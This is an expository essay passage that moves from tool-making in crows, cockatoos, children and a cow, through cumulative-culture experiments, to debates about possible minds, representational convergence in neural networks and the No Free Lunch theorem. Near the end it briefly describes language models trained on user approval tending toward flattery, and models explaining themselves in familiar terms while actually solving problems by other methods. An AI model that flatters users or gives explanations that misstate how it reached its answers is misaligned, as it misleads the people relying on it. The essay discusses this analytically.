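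Wild chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys also meet Lane Fox's condition, because they choose heavier stones for fresh nuts than for dry ones, as the cognitive scientists Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) note in *The elephant in the room*. This is evidence against the definition even for defenders who might ask for more than a stripped stem. After Goodall, it was more useful to ask how an animal comes to make a tool.

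### The steps of making a tool

Suppose a small bucket with a handle sits at the bottom of a narrow tube, and the only thing to hand is a straight piece of wire. Getting the bucket out, and letting others benefit, takes five steps:

1. Notice what function is missing. The wire reaches the bucket but cannot pull it up.
2. Infer what shape or material would supply it. A hook would catch the handle, and wire will hold a bend where string would not.
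3. Make the object, by bending the end of the wire.
4. Test it, and change the bend if it slips off the handle.
5. Pass it on, so that other people can copy the hook or improve it.

An animal can do some of these steps without the others. Spiders build well-designed webs without working out what a web is for, because natural selection has in effect done that second step for them. Someone who copies a neighbour's hook can skip it too. A finished tool is therefore weak evidence that its maker inferred anything, and most disputes about animal tools concern this step.

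### Betty the crow

In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, the task of lifting a bucket with a wire hook. After her mate flew off with the hook, Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a new one and lifted the bucket. Biologists knew that wild crows of her species make hooks from forked twigs, but nobody had described them bending anything. Betty seemed to have invented a method for an unfamiliar material, and textbooks soon used her as a standard example of animal intelligence.

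*Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows* (Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual method in the wild. A crow picks a forked stem, cuts away the material above and below the fork, and shapes what remains into a hook. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports that crows often bend these tools as well. In field aviaries, 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools, and 10 of the birds deliberately bent the shaft. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill. One wedged its sticks upright in holes and pulled them sideways, as Betty had done with her wire.

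Betty had spent her early life in the wild, so she may have been following a routine she already had. That routine would also explain her impressive hooks. Crows bend plant stems hard because the stems spring back, and the same force leaves a pronounced bend in soft wire.

This weakens the evidence from Betty, but she may still have understood something about hooks. In later tests she learned, over many trials, to bend straight strips of aluminium and to straighten curved ones. Rutz and colleagues suggested a control task in which Betty had the wire but did not need to bend it. If she had bent it anyway, the routine would have been the better explanation.

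Other studies tested species that have no such routine. Captive rooks have bent wire into hooks, although nobody has seen rooks use tools to find food in the wild. They might still bend twigs when they build nests, so *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* (2017) tested Goffin's cockatoos, which neither build nests nor specialise in using tools. Three of them learned to bend hooks. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (2018) reported that two of five captive orangutans also invented the hook. These animals are better evidence than Betty that an animal can find the solution for itself.

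### Children and the same hook

Young children find this task surprisingly hard. Sarah Beck and colleagues (2011) developed a version for them, and *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* describes a procedure based on it. The experimenter and the child first bend pipe cleaners around a pen, so the child knows they hold their shape. The child then sees a sticker in a bucket at the bottom of a tall transparent tube and receives one straight pipe cleaner. If the child does not succeed within a minute, the experimenter makes a hook in front of the child, who then tries again.

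About 5% of children under five solve the problem unaided, and only about half of eight-year-olds do. Yet children generally choose a hook when someone offers them one, and they can easily make one after watching an adult do it. They evidently have the dexterity to make the tool and can recognise the right one, but they fail at the second step, when they have to think of the hook themselves.

Nobody has fully explained why this is so hard. The researchers who studied individual differences tested divergent thinking (producing many different ideas) and executive functions (such as holding back a habitual response), and found that neither predicted which children would succeed. *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* (2024) describes a similar gap in infants. At ten months, they could pull in a hoop to get a toy that touched the inside of it, apparently because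 seeing the contact gave them the idea. They failed if the toy lay in the middle, though this required the same movement.

These results fit Herrmann's finding that small children surpass apes at learning from others but not at physical problems. They are hard to reconcile with the view that spontaneous invention is the mark of human intelligence, since some cockatoos make a hook that most six-year-olds do not. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the children have only a minute and experimenters often give animals many sessions. But *It's not who you know* (2026), which gave children three minutes and added a piece of string as a distraction, still describes the task as difficult for them.

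### A cow with a broom

In January 2026 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg published the first documented case of tool use by a cow. Veronika, a 13-year-old Swiss Brown in an Austrian village, had for years picked up sticks to scratch herself. According to Vetmeduni's *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, the researchers laid a deck brush in front of her, randomly varying which way the bristles pointed, and recorded which end she used and where on her body she used it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* reports that there were 70 trials. Veronika preferred the bristles for her back and scrubbed with broad strokes. She tended to use the smooth handle for her udder and belly, and moved it gently.

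Veronika did not make the broom, so her case is evidence only about choosing and using a tool. Still, it is striking that a cow chose special forms for special uses, which Lane Fox thought even apes could not do. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reports that chimpanzees are the only other non-human animals that researchers have consistently documented using a multi-purpose tool in this way. Osuna-Mascaró doubts that Veronika is "the Einstein of cows". Her owner gave her sticks and rakes to practise with, while most cattle live short lives with nothing to pick up. A species may lack tools because it lacks opportunities, which is again Macphail's point about contextual variables.

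Goffin's cockatoos prefer to hold a tool by its heavier end and turn it round if they pick up the lighter end, according to News.at's *Kakadus achten bei Werkzeuggebrauch auf probate Gewichtsverteilung* (2026). They also switch technique when their usual one does not work. In *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, Kovac (2026) describes bees that solved a new problem for a sugary reward without training, sometimes by cheating.

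Some animals may also pass tools on. Kuta (2026) reports in *Cameras Capture Adult Chimpanzees Passing Tools—and Know-How—to Their Young* that researchers in Senegal filmed wild chimpanzees showing youngsters how to fish for ants with sticks and smash baobab fruit against rocks. New Caledonian crows may have to learn how to cut their most complex tools, which have stepped edges, from pandanus leaves. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* (2025) notes that captive adults with no experience of these tools do not make them when given the leaves, even if they use sticks well, and that young wild crows take a year or more to become proficient. But no species besides humans has made anything like the long series of improvements from stone flakes to computers.

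### Reasoning about causes

One explanation for that difference is that people understand physical causes better than other animals do. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has argued that apes learn a great deal from what they see but do not interpret it through hidden causes such as force and weight. An ape might learn that large stones crack nuts, for example, without a concept of weight that it could apply to a door or a bridge. Few experiments can settle the question, because an animal that has learned enough visible patterns will often behave as if it understood the cause.

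Osiurak and Reynaud describe the human ability more precisely as technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. To cut a tomato, for instance, a person draws on the principle that something hard, sharp and narrow will go through something softer and wider. The person then looks for an object that is sharp enough and mentally simulates its motion. A separate system in the brain controls the hand. If the cut fails, the person reasons again and changes the angle or the tool.

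People can carry the same principle over from cutting a tomato with a knife to cutting a board with a saw. They usually cannot put the principle into words, so someone who fails to explain a tool may still understand it. Osiurak and Reynaud cite patients with semantic dementia, who lose much of their knowledge of what familiar objects are for but may still use tools fairly well. They link technical reasoning to a region in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* (2025) reports that the wider network is also active when people watch someone make a tool or teach others to make one.

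The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, questions how much this establishes. If technical reasoning is only ordinary reasoning applied to tools, it is unsurprising that the experiments show modern Westerners using it when they handle objects. Activity in a particular brain region does not prove that a special kind of reasoning happens there. Heyes also suggests that technical reasoning may be a skill people acquire from their culture, like literacy. For example, children in Vanuatu copy the useless steps of a procedure more faithfully than American children do, although people who reason about causes might be expected to skip them.

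### Copying and the ratchet

The other explanation is cumulative culture, in which people improve a technique over generations until it is beyond what any individual could have invented. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this to a ratchet, which turns only one way, because faithful copying preserves each improvement until someone adds another. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that people owe their success mainly to this kind of learning, since nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything they need to survive in even a single habitat.

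Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide unless people process it properly. People in parts of the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Few of them can say why every step is necessary, and someone who skipped one might not notice any harm, because low doses of cyanide do their damage over years. Portuguese traders took the plant to West Africa without the full procedure, and chronic poisoning remained a problem there for centuries. Evidently, people did not easily work out the missing steps by reasoning.

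*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying has its own weakness, because someone who follows a method without knowing why it works may not know what to change when the original material runs out.

Both sides accept that people reason and copy others. They disagree about whether a technology can keep improving if its users don't come to understand it better.

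### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gave 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. French university students chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter then set up the real wheel and released it.

Two things determine how fast such a wheel goes. Its moment of inertia, *I*, measures how hard it is to make it spin, and is smaller when the weights are near the axle. For a balanced wheel of mass *m* that rolls on an axle of radius *r* down a slope of angle *α*, the acceleration is

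*a* = *g* sin *α* / (1 + *I*/*mr*²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the axle is thin, *r*² is small and *I* matters a great deal. The other factor is the centre of mass. If the top and right-hand weights sit further out than the others, the wheel gets a better start, but this also raises *I*, so the fastest wheel is a compromise.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast.

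| | First in the chain | Fifth in the chain | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 | Maximum about 154 |
| Average test score (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 | Guessing gives 3.3 |

The chains closed about 70% of the gap between the first students' wheels and the best possible one, with no improvement in understanding.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Speeds rose at a similar rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 6 got one that covered both factors, 32 got one that covered a single factor, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Those who read about only one factor understood it better but the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels. An incomplete theory can therefore hinder the search for a better design.

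### Replies to the wheel experiment

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recounts noticing that one of the three answers on the test of understanding, "no difference", was never correct. A student who expected the answers to be equally common, and so chose "no difference" a third of the time, could score at most about 6.7 out of 10, however well they understood the wheel. Osiurak and colleagues built a copy of the apparatus, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that option, and found that understanding did rise along the chains.

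They followed this with *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), in which people received incomplete or degraded information about earlier attempts. Blind copying should work badly in those conditions, but people who can reason about the wheel should still be able to work out a good design. The researchers concluded that technical reasoning helps people converge on good solutions.

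A third team reran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, scored the written theories from 0 to 4 and found that they improved by about 0.4 points per person over the first four places in the chain. Better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the pairs test were related to neither, which the researchers attributed to the test, because it asks people to compare pictures of wheels while the task trains them to build wheels. But each person had read the previous person's theory before writing one, so part of the rise may come from people copying theories they didn't fully understand.

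In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd replied that they had never denied that reasoning plays a role. They claimed that a technology can improve without a matching improvement in people's understanding. They added that laboratory tasks make reasoning look more powerful than it is, because the objects are simple and people can study them undisturbed. Even someone who could work out how to build a kayak from driftwood and sealskin would also need warm clothes and harpoons to survive in the Arctic, and would not have time to invent everything. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015) partly supports both sides. People in the experiment improved baskets without any teaching, apparently by reasoning about causes, but the researchers thought it much less plausible that anyone could do this with objects whose workings are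 hard to see.

The replies make it doubtful that the students in the original chains learned nothing, but they do not refute the weaker claim that Derex and Boyd defend. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of such experiments, still concludes that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough for cumulative culture.

### How a tool can improve without an explanation

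Selective copying can improve a tool in relatively few trials. Suppose a bow has ten features, such as its length and string thickness, with four possible settings for each. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible designs, far too many to try. But if each feature affects performance separately, people can try the four settings of one feature, keep the best and move on to the next. They then need only 40 trials, which may be spread over several lifetimes. Someone has to measure how well each bow shoots, and others have to copy the better one, but they don't need to know why it is better.

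In real designs, features often interact, as the weights on the wheel do. People who change one feature at a time can then get stuck with a design that no single change will improve, although a much better one exists. Causal understanding is most useful here because it can suggest which features to change together. Even in Derex's experiment, the students did not search at random. They usually placed the wheel's centre of mass either in the middle or towards the upper right, where it helps, so they had some useful intuitions from the start.

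Tool-making and pattern matching can therefore overlap. Pattern matching means producing answers from regularities in past examples, and a student who looks at two earlier wheels, moves a weight and keeps the faster result is doing something close to it. A good tool does not prove that its maker understood the causes involved. A person, animal or machine that relies on past examples may still be able to improve a tool if something tests the results and keeps the better ones.

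Changing the problem reveals more about understanding than looking at the finished tool. If the wire is replaced with string and a stiff twig, someone who knows why the hook worked can look for another way to catch the handle, while someone who only remembers its shape has little to guide them. Researchers have since given language models tool problems of this kind.

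## Which kinds of mind are possible: arguments from 1950 to 2026

Crows, apes and people all evolved, so research on them covers only some of the minds that might exist. Engineers can build machines with designs that never evolved. Since 1950, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about how much such machines could differ from people, and whether people would recognise what the machines do as thinking.

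### Turing's concession

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if the machine does well, there is little point in asking whether it thinks.

Turing saw that the imitation game favours the person. Someone who pretended to be a machine would do badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give them away. A machine might likewise lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play the game well.

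Passing the test is therefore evidence of intelligence, but failing it proves very little. A machine may even have to hide its strengths, because one that answered every sum correctly and at once would soon be identified as a machine. In Turing's sample conversation, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and gives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low.

### Sloman's two spaces

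In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman published the essay *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), its main proposal was to study how all kinds of behaving systems resemble each other and differ, instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without. Sloman thought the space of possible minds had many gaps, rather than being a smooth scale from less mind to more.

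Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, paired this design space with a niche space. A design is an architecture, the way a system divides its work among its parts, and a niche is a set of requirements. An architecture is good or bad only relative to a niche, and comparing two architectures usually produces a list of trade-offs.

Suppose one robot reacts within 20 milliseconds but cannot plan, while another plans well but takes two seconds to do it. A cup that falls one metre hits the floor after

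√(2 × 1 / 9.8) ≈ 0.45 seconds,

so only the first robot can catch it. Only the second can work out how to pack a van. Neither is the better robot until someone specifies the job. A third robot that could do both would beat them at these two jobs, so Sloman's view does not rule out every ranking. But the third robot would probably cost more and use more energy, and some niches have limits on those too.

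Sloman distinguished reactive from deliberative systems. A purely reactive system, which he thought an insect might be, responds as soon as something triggers it and cannot represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one. Running such a system faster is a smooth change, but adding deliberation means crossing one of the gaps. This fits Vinge's point about the speeded-up dog.

A system may also be unable to reach some designs from where it starts. Frogspawn can become a frog, but Sloman suspected that no environment could turn it into a giraffe. He left open whether an artificial system that began by writing programs in assembly language (instructions close to the machine's own) could extend itself by inventing higher-level languages or a new operating system. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a system can adopt a better design only if it can get there from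 its current one.

In Sloman's terms, Turing's imitation game is one small region of niche space, so a machine could pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

### Yudkowsky's map

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, as if they were one kind of thing. He argued that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, because AI designs don't have to have a common ancestor, while people and petunias share ATP synthase, a molecular machine in their cells that has hardly changed in two billion years.

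On his map, humans are a tiny dot inside a region of minds that are smarter but still recognisably people. That region sits inside a larger one, which contains whatever those minds might grow into, and all other possible minds lie beyond it. The space of possible minds is part of an even larger space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection because it designs complex things without being a mind.

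Yudkowsky supported his warning by counting the possible specifications of minds that fit in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion, a number with about 301 billion digits. Each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that some mind has a given property to be true. He concluded that people should avoid saying that all minds do something or that none do.

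The count is less informative than it looks, for three reasons. Most strings of bits do not describe a mind. Many of those that do may differ only in trivial ways. Yampolskiy, for example, proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one and repeatedly changing its favourite number from N to N + 1. Finally, the number of possible minds does not weaken a claim that follows from a constraint they all share. For example, every mind that runs on a finite computer has a finite memory, however many there are.

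Above all, the number of possible minds doesn't show which ones somebody is likely to build, which is what people want to know. Yudkowsky himself advised predicting what a particular mind will do from how it is made, instead of imagining oneself in its place. This advice is sound even if the machines people build all fall within a small part of the range of possible minds.

Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, borrowed Sloman's phrase for a space that includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but didn't, and every AI that people could build. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, was particularly interested in how consciousness is distributed through this space. He tended to think that a machine could have human-level intelligence without being conscious. He also thought aspects of consciousness that occur together in people might occur separately in machines,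 so that a machine could be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering.

Shanahan had seen something similar when he ran DQN in his laboratory. DQN is a program by the AI company DeepMind that learns Atari video games from scratch. In *Space Invaders*, its gunship moved erratically and uselessly for hours, and then the program became very good. A person sees objects and simple rules within minutes, but Shanahan thought the program never understood the game in that way, though nobody could have told this from its final score.

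### Minsky's aliens

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued nearly the opposite, that people could talk with cooperative, intelligent aliens because both would think in similar ways. He called his arguments "very weak", but they remain the clearest case for expecting different minds to have something in common.

Minsky's first argument is economic. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, which are hard to manage without certain ideas, such as the idea of an object. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, about a quadrillion. A mind that treated every scene as a whole would never meet the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. Dividing scenes into objects makes some combinations predictable. Minsky thought that intelligent aliens would also need ideas of causes and goals, and ways of breaking a hard problem into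 easier ones.

The second argument, which Minsky called the sparseness principle, is about how few simple ideas there are. He and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing all possible Turing machines (simple abstract computers, each defined by a set of rules), starting with the smallest. Among the first few thousand, some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. All the rest counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A machine that counted in a similar but slightly different way would have to be far more complicated, so any search that starts with simple processes would find ordinary counting first.

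Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose 139 and 145 were the same number. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 = 9 = 6 + 3 = 3. A sum can now be smaller than the numbers added, so this system can't be used for counting. Minsky inferred that anything that resembles arithmetic either is arithmetic or is enormously complicated, which is why people who disagree about much else can agree perfectly about numbers.

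Yudkowsky and Minsky can both be right, because Yudkowsky counts possible minds and Minsky asks which ideas a search reaches first. A search that tries shorter programs first reaches every 10-bit program within 2,046 attempts, but it may need 2.2 trillion to reach a 40-bit program. Different searchers will therefore tend to find the same short programs, even though there are vastly more long ones.

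However, which programs are short depends on the machine that runs them. Minsky listed Turing machines, and the simplest processes for a brain or a neural network may be different. He granted that introspection is a poor guide to what is simple. Standing on two legs feels easy because complex machinery in the brain handles it, and some aliens might find it astonishing. He also allowed that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can have all kinds of variants, and that far more advanced aliens might have concerns that people could not understand. So his argument gives most reason to expect common ground in arithmetic and planning, and least in the interests of a superintelligence.

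### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minsky could search only a few thousand tiny machines, but researchers can now compare large neural networks trained on different material. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these representations are becoming more alike as networks grow, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. They proposed that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

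Their main measure asks whether two networks agree about which things are similar. It uses 1,024 pictures with captions, from Wikipedia. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures whose representations are closest in the image network. They do the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common,

score = shared neighbours / 10,

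averaged over all the pictures. For one pair of networks it was 0.135, or between one and two neighbours in ten. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023 ≈ 0.01. More capable language models scored higher, and this was the trend that suggested convergence.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. On some measures, longer lists of numbers raise the similarity score even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, so the best score will be fairly high by luck alone. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and counted only similarity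 beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were near neighbours, but not on the exact distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement on neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two networks may both match a car with another car because there are so few cars. With more to choose from, the image network might pick a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the image-text score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still well above chance, but pairs of networks of the same type kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between image and text held steady only when the neighbourhood also grew, to 1% of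 the collection, which suggests that both networks group cars together but arrange them differently within the group.

Koepke and colleagues compared this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every species has its own *Umwelt*, the world as it perceives it. A tick perceives its surroundings through heat and a bat through echoes, so their worlds overlap only in part. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a related point mathematically in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that the hypothesis requires one of the strongest kinds of agreement but the evidence for it comes from measuring one of the weakest.

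Similarity between networks may also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion adjustable numbers. On a scale where 1 means the same layout, the trained models scored 0.612 and untrained, randomly initialised ones scored 0.864, so training had made them less alike. The trained models were most alike in how they represented a problem, and less alike in the later processing that turned it into an answer.

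Two studies from November 2026 are more favourable to the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues had reported that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend persists if the captions are clean and informative. With such captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with an image network was 0.66, against 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics. Agreement between image and text networks rose above 0.3, while networks of the same type reached about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues still used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result does not resolve the objection about fine detail.

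Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested what representations do inside a network. For each word, they found the direction of change in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that would line up one model's directions with another's, fitting it on some words and testing it on others. In one test, they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model that had only processed text, rotated it, and added it to the visual part of another model while it processed a photograph of a dog. The second model then answered "elephant".

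The method also worked with image classifiers that had never processed text, which is hard to explain if the two kinds of network share only a vague grouping of topics. However, those classifiers had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had chosen.

The same difficulty affects the whole debate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not prove that networks represent the same reality, since they may share spurious correlations. If most photographs of cows include grass and most captions about cows mention fields, two networks could agree about cows and both be wrong about what makes something a cow. People also chose what to photograph and describe, so the networks' agreement could come from the world, as Minsky's argument predicts, or from the people who described it. Crows and apes are better evidence because neither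 learned from the other. The closest equivalent for machines would be networks trained on sensor readings that no person has selected or labelled.

### Karpathy's comparison

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributed the differences between minds mainly to the pressures that shaped them. He wrote that animal intelligence is only a single point, or a little cloud, in the space of intelligences. Natural selection shaped animals for survival, while commercial competition shapes language models. The table lists the main pressures he described and the traits each should favour.

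| System | Pressure | Traits to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Keeping a body alive in a dangerous world | Fear, self-preservation, constant learning |
| Animals | Living with others of their kind | Insight into other minds, bonding, concern for status |
| Language models | Imitating human text | Ability to take on many styles and characters |
| Language models | Rewards for completing tasks | Guessing what the task rewards |
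| Language models | Approval from users | Flattery |

Karpathy also expected language models to have more uneven abilities than animals, because an animal that fails at one vital task dies. For example, a design that succeeds 99% of the time on 19 tasks and never on a twentieth has a higher average success rate (94%) than one that succeeds 90% of the time on all 20. But if survival requires succeeding at every task, and the outcomes are independent, the first design never survives and the second survives about 12% of the time.

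| | Average success | Chance of succeeding at all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 94% | 0% |
| Design B | 90% | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% |

Training that rewards the average favours A. If every failure is fatal, only B has any chance of surviving.

The contrast holds only for tasks that animals face in their niche. Desert ants did not evolve to cope with being carried sideways by an experimenter, and they fail at it completely. Abilities that look even within an animal's niche can be very uneven outside it. Engineers can also add a neglected task to a model's training once they notice the weakness, whereas natural selection can correct one only over generations.

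### The pull of human text

Karpathy called language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but added that they are still rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from what people have made. In an interview the month before, quoted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), he had described them as "ghosts or spirits" that come from imitating people. He thought engineers could and should make them more animal-like over time.

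Learning to imitate human text should make models think like humans in some respects. People write about fear, ambition and jealousy, so a model can reproduce these drives even though it did not acquire them through selection for survival. They would probably depend on context more than an animal's do, with fear appearing when the model writes a frightened character and disappearing when it writes a calm one. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the similarities between vision and language models reflect subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

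The pull can also hold a model back. In the interview, Karpathy said the coding agents of 2025 kept misunderstanding a program he had written in an unusual way, because they remembered too well how people usually write such programs. Models have since become much better programmers, so this example is better evidence of the pull's direction than of its current strength.

Training a model to predict human text is also very close to training it for Turing's imitation game. A model that predicts such text well will seem human in written conversation, however it works internally, so its conversation is weak evidence that it would behave like a person in other niches.

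Rewarding models for completing tasks leads less reliably to human-like thought. If a program checks whether a proof is correct, a strange proof gets the same reward as a familiar one. As this kind of training grows relative to imitation, models become less likely to keep to human methods, except where Minsky was right that there are few others. Training on user approval has the opposite effect, at least on the surface, because people prefer answers they can follow. A model trained in all these ways could learn to explain itself in familiar terms while solving problems by methods that no person would use.

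## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale: the dispute from 1997 to 2026

To say that machines have passed people in intelligence, someone has to combine many abilities into one score and decide how much each counts. Much of the dispute is about whether any choice of weights is better than another. A well-known mathematical result shows that if every possible problem has the same weight, no learner is better than any other.

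### The No Free Lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch result is a family of theorems. David Wolpert published the first ones, about learning from examples, in the 1990s, and he and William Macready added one about search problems in 1997. As Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the theorems prove that if all problems are equally likely, all methods perform equally well on cases they have not yet seen.

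Suppose a hiker finds three kinds of berry, tastes two of them and wants to predict the taste of the third. Each is either sweet or sour, so there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. If the first two taste the same, the hiker guesses that the third will match them. Otherwise, the hiker guesses "sweet".

| First berry | Second berry | Third berry | Guess | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Sweet | Sweet | Sweet | Yes |
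| Sweet | Sweet | Sour | Sweet | No |
| Sweet | Sour | Sweet | Sweet | Yes |
| Sweet | Sour | Sour | Sweet | No |
| Sour | Sweet | Sweet | Sweet | Yes |
| Sour | Sweet | Sour | Sweet | No |
| Sour | Sour | Sweet | Sour | No |
| Sour | Sour | Sour | Sour | Yes |

The rule is right in four of the eight worlds, and so is every other rule. Whatever the first two berries taste like, the third is sweet in one world and sour in another, so any guess is right in exactly one of the two. A hiker who always guessed the opposite of what the rule predicts would be right in the other four worlds.

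Wolpert applies this to scientific method. Researchers often choose between methods by holding back some of their data and keeping the method that best predicts the held-back part. Averaged over all possible problems, a researcher who always kept the method that predicted it worst would do just as well.

### Why the actual world is different

Nobody would hire the second researcher, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* why the theorem does not require anyone to. Treating all worlds as equally likely means assuming that learning is impossible, because however many berries the hiker tastes, the next is still equally likely to be sweet or sour. They argue that Wolpert has not justified this assumption.

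With other probabilities, the tie disappears. Suppose the two worlds in which all three berries taste the same have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six share the remaining half equally. The hiker's rule is now right with probability

1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3,

and the opposite rule with probability 1/3.

Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely to show that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it meets, but he does not claim that the assumption is true. He adds that it is not enough to say that some problems are more likely than others in the real world, since the likelier ones might favour the perverse hiker. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker version of the theorem, that every fixed rule for turning data into conclusions fails in some situation where another rule succeeds.

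In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence that real data contain patterns, so a short program can often reproduce a long file. Fewer than one in 500,000 random files can be shortened by even 20 bits. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues showed that networks designed for photographs could find real regularities even in tables about airline delays and advertising clicks, which have no visual structure.

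Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued on theoretical grounds that a preference for simplicity could let one algorithm succeed in every interesting field. Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind assume something about the world instead of proving it. He is right, but a measure of intelligence for this world can reasonably depend on facts about it. The no free lunch theorem rules out a learner that is best in every conceivable world, but not one that is very good at most problems that actually come up.

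### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter used the preference for simplicity to build a single scale for every possible mind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ.

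- The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions, such as a game or a maze. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could describe, even if it behaves partly at random.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Its maximum is 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
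- The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for most.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads becomes the better guess, and an agent that notices this will earn more.

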